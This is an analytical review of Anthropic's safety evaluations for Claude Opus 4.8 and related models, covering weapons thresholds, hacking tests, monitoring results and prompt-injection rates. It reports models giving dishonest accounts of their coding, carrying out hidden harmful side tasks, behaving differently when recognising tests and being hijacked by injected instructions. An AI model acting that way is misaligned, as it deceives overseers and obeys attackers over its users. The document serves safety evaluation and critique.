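For hacking, though, being safer than Mythos Preview is little evidence that Opus 4.8 is safe. When Anthropic tested attacks on Firefox with safeguards off, Mythos Preview built a full working attack in 70.8% of attempts, Opus 4.8 in 8.8% and Opus 4.7 in 1.2%. Opus 4.8 was much weaker than Mythos Preview, but better at this than any Claude model previously available to the public. With safeguards on, both Opus models scored zero. Both reviewers noted that Anthropic does not seem to have had anyone try to get round the safeguards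 in these tests, as a real attacker would.

### The reworded threshold

Between the two cards, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make such weapons. The new one covers only models that replace expertise held by a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification and said its earlier arguments still worked.

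*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the change raises the threshold, so a model below the new one might still be above the old one. thezvi agrees, calling the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass, and doubts that such a project would need world-leading specialists.

The new threshold is easier to cross than the old one in one respect, so findings that a model fell below the old threshold do not automatically carry over. The old wording covered only weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while a footnote to the new wording includes weapons that are comparable to it. The biological experts who tested Mythos Preview had explored events much worse than COVID-19, so their results do not directly cover everything that now counts. The gap probably matters little, because causing a smaller disaster is likely to require many of the same rare skills, but Anthropic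 should have made that argument.

In April, Anthropic had also admitted that Mythos Preview and many other models already met the old threshold if it was read literally, because they made the relevant groups more productive. On that reading, the argument's first premise was false. The argument works only if the threshold always meant something like access to a world-leading expert, which is roughly what Anthropic had tested for. The new wording is therefore closer to the evidence, but Anthropic promises the public less with it than with the old wording.

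### Alignment and prompt injection

Opus 4.8 does not fall between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on every measure of risk, as it would if less capable models were always safer.

In some respects, Opus 4.8 behaved better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran about 2,600 automated investigations of Opus 4.8's behaviour. Separate tests found that it gave dishonest reports on its own coding about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview. It was also easier to monitor. When researchers told the models to carry out a harmful side task without being noticed, Opus 4.8 mentioned the task in its visible reasoning in about 93% of attempts, compared with about 21% for Mythos Preview.

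There are reasons to discount some of these results. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, deception and cooperation with misuse rose modestly. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also raises the concern that models from the same family, which did much of the evaluating, might share its blind spots. Mythos Preview itself investigated Opus 4.8, checked whether it was underperforming on purpose, and reviewed a draft of the findings, which weakens an argument that compares the two models.

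In other respects Opus 4.8 was worse. It refused 81.7% of harmful tasks that involved controlling a computer, against 93.75% for Mythos Preview. It was also easier to hijack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads. The table shows how often attackers succeeded at least once in a scenario, with safeguards on and the models allowed to reason before acting:

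| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | 37.5% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Controlling a computer, 200 attempts | 57.1% | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| Browsing, 10 attempts | 3.9% | 12.4% | 6.2% |

The computer-control test had only 14 scenarios, so the exact percentages mean little. But single attempts also succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 (5.11%) than against Mythos Preview (0.32%). Anthropic said in its summary that safeguards closed the gap with Opus 4.7 in practice. This holds for browsing but clearly not for controlling a computer, where thezvi considered the result "a full dealbreaker".

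The cause may have been an attempt to make the model more honest. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic had removed some training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, because that training had contributed to misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.7. thezvi suspects that this left Opus 4.8 easier to trick. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why honesty and robustness moved in opposite directions.

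Opus 4.8 also outperformed Mythos Preview at running political influence campaigns, a dangerous capability. Anthropic tested versions of both models with reduced training against harmful behaviour in two simulated scenarios. Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the success criteria in one and 55.1% in the other, compared with 59.5% and 42.1% for Mythos Preview. The public version of Opus 4.8 refused both tasks almost at once, and Anthropic thought the model would still need a lot of human direction. Anthropic's policy does not treat such campaigns as a catastrophic risk, so the result did not affect its conclusion. The EU's Code of Practice does cover harmful manipulation, and under it the result would be a strong reason not to call Opus 4.8 similarly safe for that risk.

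### Later models and their reference points

A month later Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, again having run only automated tests for weapons risk. Anthropic described its capabilities as comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and repeated the conclusion it had drawn about that model. But nobody had given Opus 4.8 the expert tests either. Anthropic had now extended a finding from an early snapshot to the final Mythos Preview, then to Opus 4.8, then to Sonnet 5.

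Anthropic could have shortened the chain by comparing Sonnet 5 directly with Mythos Preview. On the first long task, Sonnet 5 scored 0.79, above Opus 4.8 at 0.77 but below Mythos Preview at 0.81. On the virology questions it scored 0.45, below both. These scores support the conclusion better than Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.8 does, because Sonnet 5 outscored Opus 4.8 on the first task.

For AI research, Anthropic used a better reference, Claude Mythos 5, which it had assessed directly. Sonnet 5 scored worse than Mythos 5 on all five of the automated tests reported, so the a fortiori argument holds on those tests. For misalignment, Anthropic relied partly on new tests of Sonnet 5 and partly on earlier documents, including its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing that document, Anthropic had clarified that some statements in it concerned only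 failures similar to those already seen in Mythos Preview, so they would not cover a later model that fails in a new way.

In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, a public model that it had assessed in its own right as posing very low alignment risk. The word "overall" allows for exceptions. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was ahead of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on some evaluations but less able at the most dangerous tasks, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on them. If so, the comparison may hold for the tasks that matter most, but evaluators have to show that by testing those tasks, not by relying on a general ranking.

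Opus 4.8 is now part of Fable 5's safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the same happens with a broad range of biology questions. If Anthropic was wrong about what Opus 4.8 can do with biology, the mistake now also affects Fable 5.

The strongest models have also moved closer to the threshold. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. It reached the same finding for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". As the reference model gets closer to the threshold, a new model that beats it on one test for unexplained reasons is more likely to be over the threshold, and evaluators will need the expert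 tests that Anthropic skipped for Opus 4.8.
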